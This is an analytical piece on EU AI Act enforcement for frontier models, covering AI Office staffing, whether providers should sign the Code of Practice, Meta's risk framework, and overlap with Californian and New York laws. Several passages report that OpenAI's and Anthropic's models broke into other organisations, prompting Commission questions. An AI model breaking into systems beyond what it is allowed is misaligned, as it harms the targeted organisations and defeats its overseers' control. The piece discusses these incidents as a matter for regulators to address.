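Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, partly because they cover different groups. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers, probably the AI safety unit.

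The Associated Press (AP) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new, the staff doing this work would have almost doubled, but the existing unit is about that size, so AP may have been describing the same team. The safest estimate is therefore about 40 people.

The AI Office has an estimated 40 people supervising general-purpose models, or about four for each of the ten or so providers of the most advanced models. They have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and replies to requests, and follow up incidents. The Office has also become responsible for many AI systems built by model providers. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, four times the current estimate.

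The shortage is likely to affect model evaluations most, because a lawyer can spot a missing document but only a skilled tester can tell whether a developer tried seriously to draw out a model's abilities. Virkkunen said in October that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them well took expertise and time. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel or other experts, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to test frontier models.

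The AI Office has too few staff to check every provider thoroughly, but it could check some at random. If it chose two of the ten each year, each provider would face a 20% chance of having its claims tested, which would give all ten a reason to be accurate. Article 92 may not allow a full evaluation without a particular concern, but the AI Office could start by requesting the raw results behind one claim in a Model Report.

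### Pressure from both sides

Several groups want the Commission to use its powers firmly. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to EU leaders, calling on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to WSGR, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also argued for strong enforcement of AI rules.

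The letter also says that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a better argument for more staff than for immediate fines. If the Commission fined a company on weak evidence and lost in court, other providers would have less reason to take its next warning seriously.

Delaying enforcement also has risks. Christoph argues that the AI Office's first months will influence whether providers take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. If a company lets its agents break into other organisations and receives only letters, its competitors may conclude that strong containment is not worth the cost. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics in Europe have already faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

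President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. Uuk reports that the US government opposes international AI rules, saying they harm innovation, while Virkkunen argues that good rules create the trust that innovation needs. She has said that the EU will continue to enforce its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that she has also argued the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws.

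The Commission has questioned companies in Europe and Asia as well as America, so its requests so far do not suggest that it is singling out American companies. The two companies that may face proceedings are American, but both had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations. The accusation of bias would be more convincing if the Commission did nothing about a similar incident at Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese developer. The Commission can best defend itself by applying the same standard to every provider and publishing its reasons.

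No public evidence shows that American pressure has delayed a case. Bloomberg's sources did not say why a decision on proceedings might slip to January, and the Commission may simply need more time to read the replies. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. But Trump remains president, so a large fine on an American company could still cause a dispute with Washington.

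## Should a provider sign the Code of Practice or show compliance another way?

Every provider of a systemic-risk model has the duties in Article 55, but it can choose how to show that it meets them. Article 55(2) allows it to follow a code of practice, comply with a European harmonised standard, or use "alternative adequate means":

| Route | Legal effect | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
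| Code of practice | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | The Act presumes that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers | Apparently not |
| Alternative adequate means | The provider explains its own measures, and the Commission assesses them | Yes |

### Why the Code does not create a presumption

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. In the Eduverse text of Article 55(2), only compliance with such a standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity". If a standard explained how to protect model weights and the developer of Model B complied with it, the Commission would have to treat the developer's protection as adequate unless it could show otherwise. If the developer had followed the Code instead, it could present this as evidence,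 but the Commission would not have to presume that the protection was adequate.

Lawyers and commentators often miss this difference. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, tells companies that joining the Code should give them a presumption of compliance. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* predicts that regulators will assume that companies complying with the Code also comply with the Act. Regulators may well do so, but the Act does not require it. A signatory that relied on the presumption could be found in breach of the Act where the Code requires less, as it does when it exempts some weaker models from its security commitment.

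As of early December 2026, the European standards organisations do not appear to have published a harmonised standard for these duties. The Code is meant to fill the gap until they do, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

The first standard could create a problem, because providers may rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If that standard covered only cybersecurity, a literal reading would end the Code's role for all four duties, even though the standard would give a presumption of conformity for only one. Letting providers keep using the Code for the other three would be more sensible, but the Act does not settle the point. A signatory can prepare by organising its evidence under the four duties as well as the Code's ten commitments.

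Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act. In practice, the Commission relies on its own finding, shared by the AI Board of member states' representatives, that the Code is adequate.

### What signing brings

The main benefit of signing is knowing how compliance will be judged. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. By signing, the developer of Model B can prepare for questions about its risk tiers and trigger points instead of guessing what the AI Office will accept as an adequate assessment.

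The Commission warns that providers who do not sign may also face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Outsiders cannot yet check whether this happens, since the Commission has named few of the companies it has questioned. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and still had to answer formal questions about the break-ins by their models, so signing offers little protection after a serious incident.

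Talking to the AI Office may matter as much as signing the Code. According to Mondaq, the companies that received requests about missing training summaries had also stayed out of the informal compliance dialogues.

Signing may also reduce a fine. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a company that follows the Code can still be fined, but that the AI Office will take its commitments into account when setting the amount. Mayer Brown (2025) says only that they "could" be a mitigating factor. Mayer Brown's more cautious wording is safer, because a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to leniency.

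Signatories also have a say in how the Code works in practice, through a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Latham & Watkins suggests that the records a signatory keeps could help it defend itself against a damages claim.

### What signing costs

A signatory gives up some of the flexibility in the Act's general wording. For example, if it reports a theft of model weights after eight days, it has missed the Code's five-day deadline. A non-signatory could still argue that the same report met the Act's looser standard. The Code is not legally binding, so the Commission would still have to show that the signatory breached the Act, but the signatory would struggle to defend the delay after agreeing to the deadline.

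The Code's commitments may also become more detailed over time. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning four kinds of responsibility. With a checklist, signatories don't have to guess what the commitment means, but their omissions are easier to find.

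Latham & Watkins warn that the Code's rules on company structure may conflict with a provider's existing arrangements, and that complying with the Safety and Security chapter takes considerable administrative work. A provider that doesn't sign would still have to do some of that work, because Article 55 applies to it too.

Providers can sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time, but a company that withdrew during an investigation would still have to explain what it did while it was a signatory. The European Commission says it will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version.

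New signatories should not count on the patience that the AI Office showed the first ones. In 2025, the Office said it would assume good faith if signatories needed time to put every measure in place, because the Code was new, but that reason is much weaker now.

### Who signed, and why

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the full Code. Anthropic announced its decision in July 2025, saying that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed even though it warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

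The full list has 21 signatories, but fewer companies follow the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter applies only to signatories that have a systemic-risk model or choose to apply it to one of their other models, and the list includes smaller firms such as Pleias and Fastweb.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety", while Outlook Business reports that it considers the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. For the duties in Article 55, xAI has the same benefits as a full signatory. The European Commission says the company must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

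xAI must still meet the duties covered by the two chapters it refused to sign. Maynard, who tracks the training summaries that companies publish, found one for Grok 4.5 and warns against assuming that a company that signed has published a summary, or vice versa.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It cited "legal uncertainties" and accused the EU of overreach, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

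The complaint about overreach has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, a standing Framework or a five-day deadline for reporting theft. The Code's drafters could reply that the Act's duties mean little without such details, and that signing is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues worry instead that codes and standards leave companies too much discretion.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse to sign. The Code leaves questions open, such as how large a safety margin must be, but a company that refuses to sign is left with the Act, which is even vaguer. Refusing makes more sense for a company that expects to dispute what the Act means, because signing would mean endorsing the Code's interpretation beforehand.

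In the summer of 2026, Meta did accept a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

The US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The prospect of extra requests puts pressure on companies, but Meta's experience suggests that they can resist it. Meta placed its Muse Spark model on the EU market on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Public Summary of Training Content*, 2026), nine months after it refused to sign.

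### Alternative adequate means, and the case of Meta

A provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil its duties. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The provider can fill each gap or argue that its own approach works equally well.

This makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Latham & Watkins expect the AI Office to look for comparable standards, but say that holding these companies to the Code's exact requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. For example, a company could have an internal team test its model and argue that the team is independent enough. The AI Office could reject that argument if the testing was inadequate, but not merely because the Code requires external testers.

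Whatever Meta has sent the AI Office is confidential, but its public documents give some idea of how it could make its case. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. A comparison with the Code shows where Meta would have the most to explain:

| Subject | The Code | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|
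| Models covered | Systemic-risk models, normally those above 10^25 operations | Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or likely to be especially capable in a listed risk area |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| Outside experts | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | Involved "where appropriate" |
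| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | Critical incidents reported "as appropriate" |
| Report on each model | Sent to the AI Office, almost always without redactions | Published, with trade secrets removed |
| Benefits of the model | Not mentioned in the rules on acceptable risk | Considered together with the risks |

The difference in compute could matter most. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model under the Act, but Meta's policy would cover it only if the company expected it to be unusually capable. The policy also treats radiological and nuclear risks as a subject for further research and does not list harmful manipulation among its main risks.

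In other respects, Meta's policy is very similar to the Code. Meta reviews the policy at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the policy is no longer adequate. The review looks 12 months ahead, and Meta records changes in a public log. Its chief AI officer must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the risk work. The Code has close equivalents for all of these measures.

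Meta also uses risk levels in much the same way as the Code. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the model reached the company's "high risk" level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released it in July after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The 2025 version of Meta's policy barred the company from releasing a high-risk model or continuing to develop a critical-risk one. The new version allows both if safeguards are sufficient.

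Meta could find it harder to justify who makes that decision. Its chief AI officer supervises the director responsible for risk assessment, and either of them can approve a launch. The Code presumes that a company's arrangements are adequate if the executive who monitors risk does not run the activities that create it. Meta could point to its separate internal governance team and its board, but it would have to show that they can challenge the chief AI officer in practice.

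Meta's refusal to sign the Code therefore changes its risk management less than one might expect. It mainly means that the company has no fixed deadlines and more to explain about how it complies.

### What Chinese providers disclose

No Chinese company is on the Commission's list of signatories. The public evidence of how Chinese providers comply consists mostly of training summaries. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now also lists summaries from ByteDance and DeepSeek. Maynard could not find one for Kimi K2.5 on Moonshot AI's official site.

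More summaries would be welcome, but a list of training sources does not contain information about systemic risk, such as whether DeepSeek has tested its model's ability to attack a hospital network. The companies may have given the AI Office that evidence privately, but they have the same duties as Meta and no comparable public account of how they meet them.

Signing the Code does not guarantee a good summary either. The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary two grades, and DeepSeek's received a D+ for both. Microsoft, which has signed the Code, received a D and an F for its Phi-4 summary.

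### One risk process for several laws

A company that sells its models worldwide can use much of the same work under American state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both concern the most advanced models, and they differ from the EU's rules mainly in scope and severity:

| | EU systemic-risk duties | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
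|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The same figures as in California |
| Framework | Under the Code, the full version goes to the AI Office | The company publishes it | The company publishes it |
| Incident deadline | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
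| Audit | No general audit; the Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A company should make the same comparison for Illinois' SB 315, and check in particular whether it has to pay for an independent audit.

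Model B took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is above the EU threshold but below the American ones. If its developer trained a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned enough revenue, all three sets of rules in the table would apply. It would then make more sense to run one set of evaluations, keep one file of evidence and write a different document for each authority than to build three separate processes.

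The process should start at the lowest threshold and cover the widest range of risks. California's law concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a framework written only for California could leave out large-scale manipulation. A company that starts with the EU's list of risks can remove what California does not require, which is easier than discovering shortly before a European launch that a test is missing.

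Reporting incidents takes more care because the laws define them differently. A signatory must report a theft of model weights under the Code even if nobody is hurt, but California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The company needs someone who can decide within a day which laws apply, and a shared record of what staff learned and when. Otherwise it might give two authorities different dates for the same discovery.

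A simple way to organise the framework is to label each passage with the rule it serves. METR's sample framework labels the passages that come from particular measures of the Code. A company could add labels for the state laws, so that when a law changes, it can see at once which passages it must update.

The American laws may be less stable than the EU's. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. If that happens, a company that built its compliance process around California's rules could lose the legal reason for it but would still have its European duties.

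### Which route suits which provider?

Signing usually makes sense for a large laboratory that already tests its models thoroughly, uses outside evaluators and can meet the reporting deadlines. It would have to do most of this work anyway, and signing means it doesn't have to justify each measure separately. A laboratory that objects only to the rules on copyright or transparency can sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

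Showing compliance another way suits a large laboratory that has its own mature process, enough staff to write the gap analysis and answer additional questions, and a specific reason to avoid the Code. That reason might be a dispute over the Act's scope or a safety method that the Code does not fit. A mismatch in methods will rarely be decisive, because the Code lets signatories use other methods if they can show that the results are at least as safe, as the Center for AI Safety notes. Refusing to sign does not let a company do less testing.

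A smaller European provider should first check whether it has a systemic-risk model. If it does not, it can sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which cover duties it already has, and leave the safety chapter until it plans a much larger training run. If it is about to cross the threshold and has no good grounds for contesting the classification, the Code is probably the cheapest route. The Code provides a ready-made structure with simpler options for small firms, while designing and defending an alternative would require expensive lawyers and engineers. Before signing, the provider should get quotes for outside evaluation and the required security, because signing commitments it cannot afford to meet would be worse than not signing.

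For an open-weight developer, this choice matters less than how capable its model is. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer does not need the Code's safety chapter. If it is above the threshold, the developer has to show that the risks are acceptable even after users remove the safeguards, whether or not it signs. Signing has some advantages for such a developer, because publishing the weights ends the Code's security commitment and makes it easier to give outside evaluators access. Showing compliance another way could suit a developer with strong evidence for a method made for open models, such as removing dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining does not restore it.

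Some developers avoid the difficulty by keeping their best model closed. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Meta has also published a smaller model distilled from a larger one (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

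If a harmonised standard appears, any of these providers should consider using it for the duties it covers, since it would give them a legal presumption of compliance, which the Code does not. A large laboratory can afford to help write the standard. A smaller provider may do better to wait and see whether the standard costs less to follow than the Code.
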